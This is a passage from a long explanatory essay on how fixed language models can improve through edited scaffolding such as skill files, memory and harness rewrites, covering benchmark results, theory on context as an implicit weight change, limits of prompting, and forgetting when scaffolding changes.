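A correction contains the solution, so the agent's own work was to turn it into a rule and recognise when the rule applied. Software helped by comparing the agent's actions with the correct ones after a failure and showing where they differed, and the researchers gave the agent detailed instructions for writing rules. In the experiment the corrections came from the benchmark, but in a real bank they would come from the staff who resolved the case. Tablan and colleagues argue that such staff already produce this feedback as part of their work. If so, people still contribute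 much of the knowledge, but nobody has to spend time maintaining the scaffolding.

*Memento-Skills* (2026) automates more of the diagnosis. The system starts with five simple skill files for jobs such as searching the web. For each question, a program called a router picks a skill, the model uses it, and another model judges the answer. After a wrong answer, the system identifies the skill most responsible and rewrites it. If that skill keeps failing, the system writes a new one. It can also automatically test the changed skill and restore the old version if the test fails.

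With Gemini 3.1 Flash as the fixed model, the system built 235 skills from 788 training questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of difficult academic questions. It then answered 38.7 percent of 342 new questions correctly. A version that retrieved skills and collected feedback but never revised a skill scored 17.9 percent. On GAIA, a more varied set of practical questions, the two versions scored 66.0 and 52.3 percent, a difference of about nine of the 65 test questions. In that test, the system never used most of the skills it had revised in training.

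The comparison is fair evidence that revising skills helped with new questions, and no person wrote the revisions. But the judge apparently had access to the correct answers during training, and the developers had already trained the router's weights on skills from public code repositories. The system could write its own skills only because people had given it a way to tell right answers from wrong ones and a way to find the skills later.

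### Replacing the engineer with another agent

Memento-Skills rewrites skill files within a program that people designed. *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent rewrite the program itself, including the code for choosing what to store, retrieve and show to the model. The agent, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, acts as the engineer. In each round, the agent reads the code, scores and traces of earlier versions, proposes new ones and receives their results. A typical search tries about 60 versions in a few hours.

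The agent's work resembles a human engineer's. In one search, two early versions combined sensible code changes with a new prompt, and both scored worse. The agent suspected the prompt, separated it from the other changes, and eventually made a smaller addition that produced the best version of that search. Access to traces made a large difference. In a text classification test, the median version reached 50.0 percent accuracy when the agent could read full traces and 34.6 percent when it saw only code and scores. Adding a written summary of the results to the code and scores barely helped.

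The finished scaffolding for text classification scored 48.6 percent on three datasets, against 40.9 percent for ACE, and added less than a quarter as much context as ACE did. On nine datasets not used in the search, it averaged 73.1 percent against ACE's 70.2 percent, and this smaller margin is the better guide to how well the edits generalise.

On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the search started from two human-built agents. With Opus 4.6, its best result was 76.4 percent, and the stronger of the two starting agents scored 74.7. The difference is one or two of the 89 tasks, so most of the performance came from the model and the human design. Another human-built agent had a reported score of 81.8 percent, but Lee and colleagues couldn't reproduce it from the public code. Like LangChain's team, they used the same tasks for the search and the final score, though they did check the winning code for answers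 to specific tasks.

Meta-Harness passes the removal test in one respect, because people don't have to write the edits. However, the agent that improves the scaffolding is usually separate from the agent that uses it. When Claude Code with Opus 4.6 rewrites the program around a smaller model, the smaller model's system depends on Claude Code much as it would on a human engineer, and it stops improving if someone switches Claude Code off. Automating the engineer therefore makes the product a learner only if the automated engineer counts as part of the product.

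*Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) describes a system in which the model that solves the tasks also edits its own scaffolding. Because the system also trains the model's weights, it is a poor test of what a fixed model can learn through scaffolding alone.

### Human-written and self-written skills

The strongest evidence that people contribute something models can't easily replace came from SkillsBench. In three of its 18 combinations of model and scaffolding, Li and colleagues compared the human-written skill files with files that the agents wrote themselves. The percentages of successful runs were:

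| Agent | No skill files | Self-written files | Human-written files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.0 | 34.9 | 61.2 |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8 | 35.5 | 66.5 |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0 | 24.5 | 60.8 |

It is surprising that the self-written files did harm, and the reasons have only partly to do with their content. The team examined a small sample of runs with large differences between conditions. In the sample from Codex and Gemini CLI, the agent never looked at the generated files in 10 of 12 runs. In some Claude Code runs, writing the files used up effort that should have gone into the task. In others the files contained confident mistakes. One told the agent to treat the measurements in a 3D scan as millimetres, which made the calculated mass wrong by a factor of 1,000. (Li and colleagues later changed the test to accept that interpretation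 as well, so even this mistake was partly a matter of what the testers had decided to count as correct.)

The experiment also gave the agents nothing to learn from. An agent read the task and wrote instructions for it without solving it or receiving a score, and a new session then used those instructions. *SkillGenBench* (2026) points out that this differs from building a library before the tasks are known. It differs even more from what an engineer does when studying failures and revising a rule. The human authors had drawn on years of work in their fields, so the experiment compared their experience with whatever the model already knew. The comparison shows that expertise is valuable, but not that an agent would fail to acquire it from its own experience.

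*Skill∞* (2026) supports that reading. It reports results on SkillsBench for a system that starts with a generic skill file and improves it automatically. The agent succeeded in 60.7 percent of runs with the improved files, 56.4 percent with human-written ones and 45.5 percent with none. Files that the agent wrote for itself without this process again did slightly worse than none, at 42.9 percent. The automatic system had the advantage of producing a file for each task, while SkillsBench required its human authors to write for a whole class of problems. Even so, the result makes it hard to argue that only people can write useful skills. The unsuccessful self-written files seem to have lacked repeated revision.

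These scores can be compared only within a single paper. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) reports that the benchmark's tasks, instructions and skill files have changed between versions. *SoK* (2026), which describes an earlier version, reports a loss of 1.3 points from self-written files, compared with 8 to 11.5 points in the table.

### Moving the scaffolding to another model

Engineers can also run the removal test on the model by replacing it and keeping the scaffolding. Any improvement that carries over can't have been stored in the old model's weights.

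Much of it does carry over. GEPA prompts developed entirely with Qwen3 8B raised the average score of GPT-4.1 Mini, a stronger model from another company, by 9.0 points. Prompts developed with GPT-4.1 Mini itself raised it by 12.2, so about three-quarters of the benefit survived the change of model. Lee and colleagues used GPT-OSS-20B to develop code that finds helpful worked examples for olympiad mathematics problems. Four models that had played no part in the search also did better with it, by between 1.6 and 8.7 points. (The paper describes all five models as new to the code, which is not true of GPT-OSS-20B.)

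The memories in the banking experiment transferred in both directions. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 24.8 to 31.4 percent with the rules that Mistral Large had accumulated. Mistral Large rose from 6.4 to 28.9 percent with Sonnet's rules, although it had taken part in none of the conversations that produced them. This was higher than it scored even on its fourth attempt with its own rules.

Mistral Large gained most from another model's experience, which makes it harder to credit Mistral Large itself with the learning. But the model still matters, since the same code helped one model five times as much as another. Tablan and colleagues also cite research in which one model's memory made a different model perform worse than it did with no memory, because the notes reflected the first model's habits as well as facts about the task. A saved lesson improves behaviour only if the model can use it,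 which favours treating the two together as the system that improved. Whether that system also did the learning still depends on who or what worked out the lesson.

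## What context can do that weight changes do, and what it cannot

A saved lesson can affect a fixed model only through its context, whereas training changes the model's weights. For the rule about generated files, either method might produce the same behaviour. Whether that could always be true depends on how language models work internally, which is partly a mathematical question.

### What a rule does inside the model

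Nearly all language models are transformers, networks built as a stack of similar blocks. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers called activations, and each block revises those vectors. The model calculates new activations for each input, using the same weights each time.

Each block has two main parts. The attention layer moves information between tokens. For each token, it scores that token and the earlier ones for relevance, converts the scores into shares that add up to one, and blends the tokens' contents in those proportions. A small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes each token's vector separately.

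Suppose the coding agent is about to name the file it will edit. Without the rule, the attention layers blend information from the request and the code the agent has read, and the file in the generated folder is the most likely choice. When the rule is in the context, its tokens receive some of the attention. This changes the blended vectors, and therefore the inputs to later blocks, which makes the schema file more likely.

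Software usually keeps the intermediate results for earlier tokens in a temporary store, the KV cache, so that the model doesn't have to recalculate them for every new token. Clearing the cache loses nothing permanent, because the software can rebuild it from the text and the weights.

### Context as a temporary weight change

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, worked out what change to the weights would have the same effect as a given context. Let *x* be the token that a block is processing and *C* the context before it. The attention layer's output is *A*(*x*) without the context and *A*(*C*, *x*) with it. The MLP begins by multiplying this output by a matrix of weights, *W*. A changed matrix, *W* + Δ*W*, gives the same result without the context if

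(*W* + Δ*W*) *A*(*x*) = *W* *A*(*C*, *x*)

Many matrices satisfy this equation. The paper proves that exactly one of them is the smallest, measured by the sum of its squared entries:

Δ*W* = *W* (*A*(*C*, *x*) − *A*(*x*)) *A*(*x*)ᵀ / ‖*A*(*x*)‖²

Here *A*(*x*)ᵀ is the vector written as a row, and ‖*A*(*x*)‖ is its length, which must not be zero. The formula makes the two calculations agree just after the multiplication by *W*. That guarantees equal outputs, but other weight changes might produce the same output without making the calculations agree at that point.

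This version leaves out skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output in real transformers. For blocks with skip connections, the paper derives a longer formula that also changes a vector of constants in the MLP.

A two-dimensional example shows how the formula works. Let *W* be the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. Suppose the attention output is (1, 0) without the context and (1, 1) with it. The difference is (0, 1), and the squared length of (1, 0) is 1, so Δ*W* is the column (0, 1) times the row (1, 0), which gives a matrix with rows (0, 0) and (1, 0). Adding it to *W* gives a matrix with rows (1, 0) and (1, 1). The new matrix turns (1, 0) into (1, 1), so the block now produces the same output without the context as it did with it.

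The update works only for that query. Suppose another query's attention output is (0, 1) without the context and (1, 1) with it. The changed matrix leaves (0, 1) unchanged, which is wrong. For this query, the formula gives a different update, with rows (0, 1) and (0, 0). A model that reads a rule therefore behaves as if it had slightly different weights for every token it processes.

Dherin and colleagues emphasise that the computer never calculates any of these updates. The updates belong to a different computation that would have produced the same output. The stored weights stay the same, and the equivalent update disappears when the rule is removed from the context. Equal output is therefore not evidence of a stored change, and adding a rule to the context does not meet a mechanistic definition of continual learning that requires a stored change in the model.

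In a transformer with ten blocks, trained on simple prediction problems, the real and the equivalent computations agreed to about one part in a million. The equivalence is algebraically exact, so this agreement mainly confirms that rounding errors stay small. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the result to other token positions and fuller versions of the block.

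In both papers the update has rank one, meaning all its rows are multiples of a single row. Other researchers have changed individual facts in language models by writing rank-one updates into the weights. Those edits have the same mathematical form as the effect of a context, but they remain in the next session.

Adding a context one token at a time produces a series of equivalent weight updates, and Dherin and colleagues show that the series has the form of gradient descent. This is weak evidence that the model trains itself while it reads, because they acknowledge that any series of additions to a matrix can take that form. Their experiment is better evidence. They gave a transformer examples of a linear function to read, and separately fine-tuned its MLP weights on the same examples. Errors on new inputs fell in similar ways, and the two sets of weight changes pointed in similar directions.

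Researchers can also calculate a stored weight change from a context. The team combined the updates for up to 100 sample queries into a single fixed matrix, which they call a "thought patch". With the patch in place of the context, the model's answers to new queries came close to those it gave with the context, and closer with more sample queries. They tried this only on a one-block transformer that solved linear problems, so it may work less well for a rule file in a large model. They also suspect that, for transformers in general, no single fixed update can reproduce a context exactly.

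### Limits on what a prompt can change

Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, found a restriction in the attention layer when they studied prefix-tuning, which places trained vectors ahead of the input in every layer and leaves the weights unchanged. A prefix can do everything a text prompt can do and more, so any limit on what a prefix can do also applies to a rule file.

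Suppose a token gives 60 percent of its attention to one word of the request and 40 percent to another. A prefix that takes half of the attention leaves them with 30 and 20 percent. The ratio is still three to two, because the score between two tokens doesn't depend on what else is in the context. If a task requires the token to attend mainly to the second word, no prefix can make it do so in this layer. The prefix can only mix something of its own into the layer's output.

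Petrov and colleagues concluded that prompts can bring out or combine skills that a model gained in training, but can't teach it a task that needs new patterns of attention. In their tests, training the same number of weights could teach such a task.

The restriction is weaker in a deep network. The first layer's output depends on the prefix, so the next layer compares altered vectors and can score them differently. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) reports that prefixes change the attention patterns of language models considerably, and that longer prefixes change them more. Some of that change is consistent with the earlier result, since a prefix alters the pattern just by taking a share of the attention. But prefix-tuning performed badly in these tests, so the paper looks for another cause.

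*Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (2026) shows that even a transformer with random weights can approximate any function in a broad class, given the right soft prompt, which is a series of vectors that needn't correspond to words. Earlier work that it cites used prompts to make a transformer imitate another neural network.

What a soft prompt can do depends on the transformer's design, though. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) restates a theorem by Wang and colleagues about transformers with one layer and one attention unit. Under certain technical conditions, there are two questions that no soft prompt of any length can make such a transformer answer correctly.

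Rule files are ordinary text, so they give an engineer less freedom than a soft prompt. Petrov and colleagues illustrate this with a language of three words, in which the prompt, the question and the answer are each one word long. There are 27 ways to assign answers to the three questions but only three possible prompts, so prompting can produce at most three of those assignments.

*On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu et al., 2026) proves several limits for text prompts. For some sets of questions, no transformer can produce every possible set of answers with prompts of reasonable length. When a prompt is much shorter than the answer, it barely changes the model's average error per token. When it is far longer than the answer, it outweighs the question, and the model tends to give the same answer to all questions of the same length that end in the same token. Prompts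 whose length is proportional to the answer's can avoid both problems in some transformers. These results don't contradict the more positive theorems, because those use soft prompts or transformers built for the purpose.

These limits are hard to apply to a real agent. The theorem about long prompts doesn't establish how long a prompt has to be before the limit affects a given model. The theorem about short prompts concerns an average, which can hide a small but important effect. For example, the rule about generated files might affect only the few tokens in which the agent names a file, but those tokens determine whether the task succeeds.

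Yu and colleagues also ask when a prompt that works on a sample of tasks will work on new ones. As a rough guide, the number of sample tasks should exceed the length of the prompt in tokens, but their guarantee requires far more. For a 100-token prompt and a vocabulary of 100,000, their formula requires about 945,000 sample tasks for 95 percent confidence that the success rate on new tasks is within ten percentage points of the rate on the sample, and the engineer in the generated-files example had only 40. The guarantee has to cover every possible prompt, including absurd ones that fit the sample by luck, so it is much too strict for a sensible rule written by someone who understands the fault. Still, it is a good reason to distrust long prompts that an automatic search has fitted to a few dozen tasks.

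### How earlier training limits later prompts

The effect of a prompt also depends on what the model learned in training. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) demonstrates this with a network trained to predict coin flips. Each coin's chance of heads could be anything from zero to one, with all values equally likely, so after *h* heads in *n* flips, the best estimate of the chance that the next flip is heads is (*h* + 1)/(*n* + 2). The aim was to adapt this network to predict flips when there are only two kinds of coin.

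Suppose that half the coins in the new world land heads 80 percent of the time and the other half 20 percent. After one head, the ideal prediction is a 68 percent chance of heads on the next flip. After ten heads in a row it is 80 percent, because the coin is almost certainly the first kind. The original network predicts 67 percent after one head and 92 percent after ten. Adding a prefix of two heads and two tails, which the network treats as earlier flips, lowers the prediction after ten heads to 81 percent, but also lowers the prediction after one head to 57 percent. A shorter prefix would let the network respond faster to new evidence but make it too confident after a long run.

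The network cannot represent "one of two coins", and invented flips can't give it that ability. In the experiments, soft prompts improved the predictions but never made them ideal, and changing the weights was more flexible. Training on text from the whole internet covers far more situations than training on one family of coins, so many fewer tasks are beyond a language model, but the same problem can still arise with those that are.

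All these results concern a model and its prompt, but scaffolding can use code to get around some of the limits they show. Neither the automatic check that blocks a hand edit nor a tool that runs the generator with the right options needs the model to attend to anything new, though the model does have to call the tool.

### Conclusions from facts in context and in weights

Context has an advantage over weight changes when a model has to draw conclusions from new facts. Suppose the only mention of a company is the sentence "Arlen founded Vessik". Anyone who reads it can answer "Who founded Vessik?" A language model fine-tuned on such sentences often can't, because training has made "Vessik" more likely after "Arlen founded" without making "Arlen" more likely after a question about Vessik. If the sentence is in the context, the model can use it to answer both "What did Arlen found?" and "Who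 founded Vessik?"

*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) compared giving a model information in context with fine-tuning it on the same information. When the facts were relationships between nonsense words, the model answered reversed questions better after reading the facts in context than after fine-tuning on them. The advantage was noticeable but smaller than in tests with more plausible relationships. The paper suggests that nonsense words may interfere with the model's reasoning over a long context.

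The difference was larger with syllogisms, in which the model had to combine two statements. Before it saw the new facts, the model scored no better than chance. Fine-tuning raised its score above chance, and reading the facts in context raised it much further. A model can get some syllogisms right through word association alone. After training on "All X include Y" and "All Y include Z", it may produce "All X include Z", which is valid. But if "all" becomes "some", the same association leads to a false conclusion.

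This favours the rule file for the coding agent. If the model reads in the file that the generator builds the folder from the schema, it can infer that a new field belongs in the schema, that a missing field may mean an outdated build, and that deleting the folder does little harm. A model fine-tuned on that one sentence might repeat it without making those inferences.

The best results came from combining the two methods. The researchers had a model draw conclusions from the facts in its context and added those conclusions to the training data. Fine-tuning on the larger set worked better than fine-tuning on the facts alone, and performance improved further with syllogisms. Poor generalisation from fine-tuning is therefore partly a problem with the data, and context can help fix it.

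### Whether notes can teach a skill

Facts and rules are easy to write down, but much of what people learn at work isn't. Patel (2025), in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, compares prompt editing to teaching the saxophone through written notes. A student tries to play and leaves after the first mistake. The teacher writes down what went wrong, and the next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker without any practice. No student learns to play this way, however good the notes become.

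Patel had spent more than 100 hours building tools for his podcast with language models. The tools rewrote transcripts, picked out clips and helped with essays, and he rated the results five out of ten. Within a session, a model's suggestions became good after he had rewritten several of its paragraphs, but by the next session it no longer had what it had learned about his style. Summaries didn't solve the problem, because they sometimes omitted the reason for an improvement he had worked out with Claude Code, which then undid it.

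The saxophone analogy is most convincing for skills that the model lacks altogether. A beginner has to train lips, breath and fingers, and no text can do that. But for most of the tasks people give it, a language model reading a rule file is more like an experienced saxophonist reading notes on how a new band plays. Such notes can be very useful, and the large gains from human-written skill files in SkillsBench are strong evidence that written instructions can improve performance.

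Patel also treats instructions as the only way for users to teach a model, which leaves out most of the scaffolding. An engineer who can't describe a skill may be able to build a tool that makes it unnecessary, as the single command for running the generator did. For Patel's podcast, a program could store hundreds of his past corrections and show the model the ones most like the passage at hand. The model would then have examples of his taste without anyone having to describe it. The model might still fall short of a good human editor, who notices things Patel never corrected.

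Another reply is that weight changes could handle his examples. Fine-tuning on his edits, with some reinforcement learning, might teach a model his preferences, and he may be unable to do this mainly because no company offers it as an easy feature. If so, his complaint is about the products he used in 2025, though it would still support his wider claim that editing the prompt isn't enough.

### The case for very long contexts

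A model that improves during a session could keep what it learned if the session never ended. Patel set out this argument in June 2026 in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, before arguing against it. New employees often take six months to become productive. If a context could hold those six months, a model could learn the job within it, without transferring anything to the weights. Models already handle longer and harder tasks within a session, and more training may continue that trend.

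Someone who reads about five tokens a second for eight hours a day takes in roughly 18 million tokens in 125 working days, 18 times what fits in a million-token context. Standard attention compares every token with all the earlier ones, so 18 times as many tokens need about 324 times as many comparisons. Some forms of attention need less computation, but even people who favour long contexts concede that present models gain a lot from the first few examples and much less from later ones.

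*The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* raises a similar doubt by citing Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who has said that performance may degrade when a model trained on short contexts runs on long ones. The essay's main objection, though, is that lessons confined to a context are wasted. A KV cache that grew with every user's experience would become unmanageable, whereas people compress what they learn, which helps them generalise. Patel defines continual learning in this essay as updating the weights from deployment, so no edit to the scaffolding could count.

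The objection about storage is sound if the only alternative to weights is a complete record. But rule files and skill files also compress experience, and a company can copy them to every session. The claim about generalisation is less certain. In the tests with reversals and syllogisms, models generalised better from facts in the context than from the same facts in the weights. But those tests used small sets of facts, and mastering a job over six months may depend more on the kind of compression that training provides.

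### Whether a fixed model can imitate a learner

A deeper objection would apply even if contexts were unlimited. A program could learn the video game *Breakout* by trial and reward, adjusting its weights over a million steps. Researchers could train a transformer to predict the program's moves at every stage of that learning, then fix the transformer's weights. The transformer may imitate a beginner or an expert convincingly, but the program could go on to discover strategies that appear nowhere in the transformer's training data. To match it, the transformer would have to compute, in its activations alone, the effect of millions of further weight changes.

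Each of those changes depends on the one before it, but a transformer has a fixed number of layers in which to produce its next token. Dherin and colleagues describe a simplified attention layer, with specially chosen weights, that has the same effect as exactly one step of gradient descent. At that rate, a stack of 100 layers would perform about 100 steps for each token.

The same objection can be made by comparing the model with a human student. Suppose a developer trains a model on data that contains no linear algebra, then puts a textbook on the subject into its context. Later chapters rely on earlier ones, and a reader must understand matrices before eigenvectors. A student's brain changes over the months she spends on the book, so a sentence that made no sense in the first week is easy by the tenth. The model processes the whole book with the same weights for every token it produces,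 so on this view it could quote the book but never use its ideas to work out anything new.

One reply is that the model can write while it reasons. Each token it produces goes back in at the first layer, so a model with 100 layers that writes 10,000 tokens can carry out up to a million sequential steps. It could explain matrices in terms it can already use, then use that explanation to explain eigenvectors. The stored activations for those explanations could do much the same job as updated weights, and reinforcement learning could train a model to write notes that help it later.

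A sceptic would say that notes are only more text. The final layers may represent a new idea in rich detail, but only one token from a fixed vocabulary returns to the first layer. The model then has to reconstruct the idea from the words, and if a good explanation were enough, the textbook would already have provided it. But the model can write many explanations, identify which ones help, and tailor them to what it has already learned, which a textbook author can't do.

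Another reply is that stored context can itself act as weights. Some transformers use a simplified form of attention that stores the context as a matrix, *S*, and multiplies each new input by it, just as an ordinary layer multiplies its input by its weight matrix, *W*. If *S* were large enough, a fixed network could in principle use it to hold another network's weights and update them by any rule. Sceptics accept this, but doubt that training would ever produce such an arrangement or that anyone could afford to run it.

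The disagreement is therefore mostly about what is practical. The linear algebra experiment is still a thought experiment, but the *Breakout* one would be easier to try. Researchers could cut off the training data while the game-playing program is still mediocre, then see whether the fixed transformer beats every score in that data with strategies of its own. Improving faster than the program did wouldn't be enough, because the transformer might have copied good moves from the program's later games.

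Most edits to scaffolding don't depend on whether the objection holds. The coding agent already understood folders, generators and schemas, and only needed to be told that this folder was generated. The objection matters for a system meant to keep learning for years in fields its training never covered. Even then, a fixed model that can write and run code can also train a separate network. It could learn *Breakout* by running an ordinary learning program and calling the trained network as a tool. The system would then contain weights that change with experience, though the language model's own weights would stay fixed.

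## How well scaffolding accumulates improvements without losing old ones

Changing an agent's scaffolding can cause forgetting even though the fixed model loses nothing from its weights. The agent's behaviour also depends on its scaffolding, so an edit that helps with one kind of task can make the agent worse at another.

### How an edit can undo an earlier one

Suppose the coding agent now handles generated files well, thanks to the rule, the tool and the check. Over the next few months its engineers make four more edits, each for a good reason:

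- The agent has been making sprawling changes, so an engineer adds the rule "Edit only the files named in the request". A request for a new field in the customer record doesn't name the schema, so the agent can no longer obey both rules.
- The team moves its advice from AGENTS.md into a collection of notes, and the software loads the three notes that best match each request. The note about generated files comes up reliably until somebody adds 20 notes about customer records.
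- An engineer changes the generator command so that it requires a version number. A skill file still gives the old form of the command, which now fails.
- AGENTS.md grows from ten lines to 300, and the agent follows each line less reliably.

An edit to the scaffolding can turn a right answer into a wrong one while the model's weights stay the same. Kang and colleagues call this harness-level forgetting. Unlike in catastrophic forgetting, the old lesson usually still exists in the current files or the project's history, and an engineer can restore it word for word. Restoring an old copy of a model's weights, by contrast, would also discard everything the model had learned since.

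Someone has to notice the loss first, though. This is harder with shared skill files, because their writers can't see the scaffolding that others will add the files to. *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?* (2026), a study of about 138,000 skill files, lists excessive length and conflicts with the agent's other instructions among the reasons public skills can fail.

### Testing each edit before keeping it

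*Harness Continual Learning* describes a system that looks for such losses before an edit takes effect. Kang and colleagues divide the scaffolding into four parts and save them together as one version:

- The Task Interface turns a request into a structured task, using prompts, templates and rules for reading the input.
- The Experience Memory holds records of past attempts and general lessons drawn from them.
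- The Capability Map lists the available tools, along with skills that the system has developed from its own experience.
- The Adaptive Router chooses which memories and skills to use and assembles the context.

After some tasks, a language model reads the results and proposes revisions, one part at a time, with several alternatives for each. A gate then decides whether a candidate, H′, replaces the current version, H. If P is the score on a set of validation tasks of the current kind, the candidate has to meet three conditions:

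P(H′) − P(H) ≥ δ

D ≤ B

H′ is valid

Here δ is the smallest improvement worth accepting. D is the number of saved cases from earlier tasks that H solves and H′ fails, and B is the maximum number of such losses the gate allows. A valid candidate produces output in the right format and calls tools only in permitted ways. A language model picks the saved cases, favouring failures and fragile successes. The model that proposes edits has no access to these cases.

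D counts the saved cases that a candidate breaks, without subtracting the ones it fixes. If a candidate breaks two saved cases and fixes five others, D is two, so a strict gate with B = 0 rejects it even though it solves three more saved cases overall. Kang and colleagues compared this strict gate with a loose one that sets no limit on losses.

One of their tests used ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores such as heating an egg and putting it on a table. The system practiced six kinds of chore in sequence, with ten tasks for each, and the model was Qwen3.5-9B throughout. They compared the system with a basic one that retrieves stored experience and with two published memory systems, MemP and MemRL. In the results below, forgetting is the drop from the best score on a kind of chore to the final score, averaged over every kind except the last.

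| Scaffolding | Final average success (%) | Average forgetting (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Static | 47.12 | n/a |
| Basic retrieval | 55.56 | 1.74 |
| MemP | 53.15 | 5.18 |
| MemRL | 60.68 | 1.76 |
| Strict gate | 61.74 | 2.64 |
| Loose gate | 62.98 | 10.94 |

The loose gate had the highest average and by far the most forgetting. It solved every test task of the last kind, which no later edits could damage, but only 19 percent of the cooling tasks, the kind just before it. The strict gate solved 28.6 percent of the cooling tasks, and MemRL solved 57.1 percent.

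The paper's text gives the score of the loose gate's best rival as 55.56 percent, but its results list MemRL at 60.68 percent, with less forgetting than either gate. These averages give each type of chore equal weight, even though some types have more test tasks than others. Counted by task, the percentages correspond to 81 successes out of 134 with either gate, 80 with MemRL and 61 with static scaffolding. The experiment is therefore good evidence that scaffolding can improve a lot while forgetting little, but it provides almost no evidence that the gate works better than a well-designed memory.

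It also didn't fully test the gate, because old chores weren't rerun, which could have changed the state of the simulation. Instead, a language model read the records of past tasks and decided whether to accept each candidate. A separate experiment with four sets of text questions did rerun saved cases, 80 from each earlier set. With no losses allowed, final accuracy was 61.25 percent and forgetting was 0.39 percent. Allowing one loss per edit raised accuracy to 63.46 percent and forgetting to 1.22 percent, while removing the limit gave 60.13 percent accuracy and 3.45 percent forgetting. Allowing one loss probably improved accuracy because a gate that allows none also blocks some useful edits. Even the strict gate allowed some forgetting, since 80 saved questions can't represent every question of their kind.

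A strict gate can also protect old abilities by accepting too few changes. When Qwen3.6-27B answered similar questions, the strict version finished at 62.00 percent, the same as without the scaffolding. The loose version reached 66.15 percent, with 7.87 percent forgetting.

In Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and build things from them, the agent faced 50 increasingly complex tasks. It got stuck after 15 with static scaffolding but completed all 50 with the loose gate. Later tasks often depended on skills such as mining and smelting, so the agent must have kept some of what it had learned. But the team didn't systematically retest finished tasks, so the result is much better evidence of accumulation than of retention.

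### Competition between old and new notes

Many systems add notes to a memory and retrieve a few for each task. *When Continual Learning Moves to Memory* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2026) tested whether this avoids forgetting. Its agent, with Qwen-Plus as the fixed model, practised on 200 tasks of one kind and then 200 of another, adding to the same memory throughout. In ALFWorld, the first kind was putting an object somewhere, and the second was cleaning an object before putting it somewhere.

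The agent stored either a full record of each attempt or a few general insights that a model had drawn from it. Earlier practice on the simpler chore lowered success on the cleaning tasks from 80.5 to 71.0 percent when the agent stored full records, but raised it from 65.5 to 72.0 percent when it stored insights. In BabyAI, a simulated grid of rooms, earlier practice lowered success by 7.5 points with records and raised it by 9.0 with insights. A record of the simpler chore shows an agent picking up an object and putting it down without cleaning it, which is misleading when the new task requires cleaning. The harm fell on the cleaning tasks that the agent couldn't do without memory, where success dropped by 26.1 points.

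Insights therefore carried over to the new task more safely than full records did. The two kinds of memory still ended only one point apart in ALFWorld, because full records had been more useful within a single kind of task and the loss only cancelled that lead.

Hu and colleagues also found that an agent can forget even when no notes are deleted. In BabyAI, the first kind of task was to go to objects, pick them up and open doors, and the second was only to find objects. When the agent stored each insight as a separate note, practice on the second kind lowered success on the first by 10.0 points. The old notes were still in memory, but many nearly identical notes about searching took most of the three places in the context. They call this memory dilution. When they bundled the insights from each attempt into one note, success on the first kind didn't fall.

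They treat separate notes as a trade-off, because the same design brought the largest gain on the second kind of task, 15.0 points. But that gain started from a very low 32.0 percent, the success rate of an agent with separate notes and no earlier practice. Earlier practice raised the rate to 47.0 percent, still below the 55.0 percent reached with bundled notes and the 49 percent reached with no memory. In this case, separate notes did worse on the new tasks and no better on the old ones, where both designs finished at 65.5 percent. Each figure averages only two runs, so small differences may be due to chance.

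### Lessons that get worse when a model rewrites them

Dilution leaves the notes intact, but many memory systems have a model merge and rewrite its old lessons as experience accumulates, which can ruin them. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, started with 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 could already solve without memory. The puzzles were modelled on ARC-AGI, a test in which the solver works out the rule that changes one coloured grid into another.

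GPT-5.4 went through 19 puzzles repeatedly, saw the correct solution to each one and updated its written lessons every time. After ten rounds, with those lessons in its context, it solved only about 53 percent of the same puzzles. When it wrote its lessons from all 19 solutions at once, it still solved every puzzle. In ten repeats on a larger set of 33 puzzles, average success also fell, from 58.5 percent without memory to 38.5 percent after ten rounds of updates.

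The solutions were correct, so the damage came from how the model turned them into lessons. To find the harmful step, the team restricted what each update could do:

| Method of updating | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Rewrite existing lessons | 43.2 |
| Add new lessons with the old ones in view | 50.0 |
| Add and delete lessons, but don't edit them | 64.0 |
| Add new lessons without seeing the old ones | 70.0 |
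| Keep full records and write no lessons | 76.6 |

Rewriting the lessons gradually removed the conditions under which they applied, so advice about one kind of puzzle started to interfere with others. When the model could see its old lessons, mistakes in them also influenced the new lessons. A crowded context wasn't the cause, because padding the prompt to about 790,000 tokens changed accuracy by less than four points.

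Stronger models had the same problem. In another test, a coding agent could freely inspect, revise and delete its own memory. With GPT-5.5, it scored 78 percent without memory, peaked at 80 and ended at 68 after 400 steps. With Claude Sonnet 5, it started at 40, peaked at 58 and ended at 48. Claude Sonnet 5 was the only one of the four models to finish above its starting point.

Full records did best in these puzzles but carried over badly in the experiments by Hu and colleagues, probably because the puzzle records came from the same families as the test puzzles, while Hu's agent used records of one chore to do another. It therefore makes sense to keep the full records even if the agent usually reads short lessons, so that a model can check the evidence when a lesson turns out to be wrong.

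*Lifelong Context Adaptation through Bidirectional Memory-Skill Learning* (Xu and Wang, 2026) describes MemCryst, a system that keeps records of past episodes and consults them when it revises a skill. After a failure, it lowers the priority of the facts and skills the agent had just used, without changing their text. On ALFWorld with Qwen3-8B, MemCryst succeeded in 63.17 percent of tasks, compared with 51.50 percent for an agent with no stored memory. Three of the four other memory systems tested did worse than the agent with no stored memory.

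### Relevant skills that cause failures

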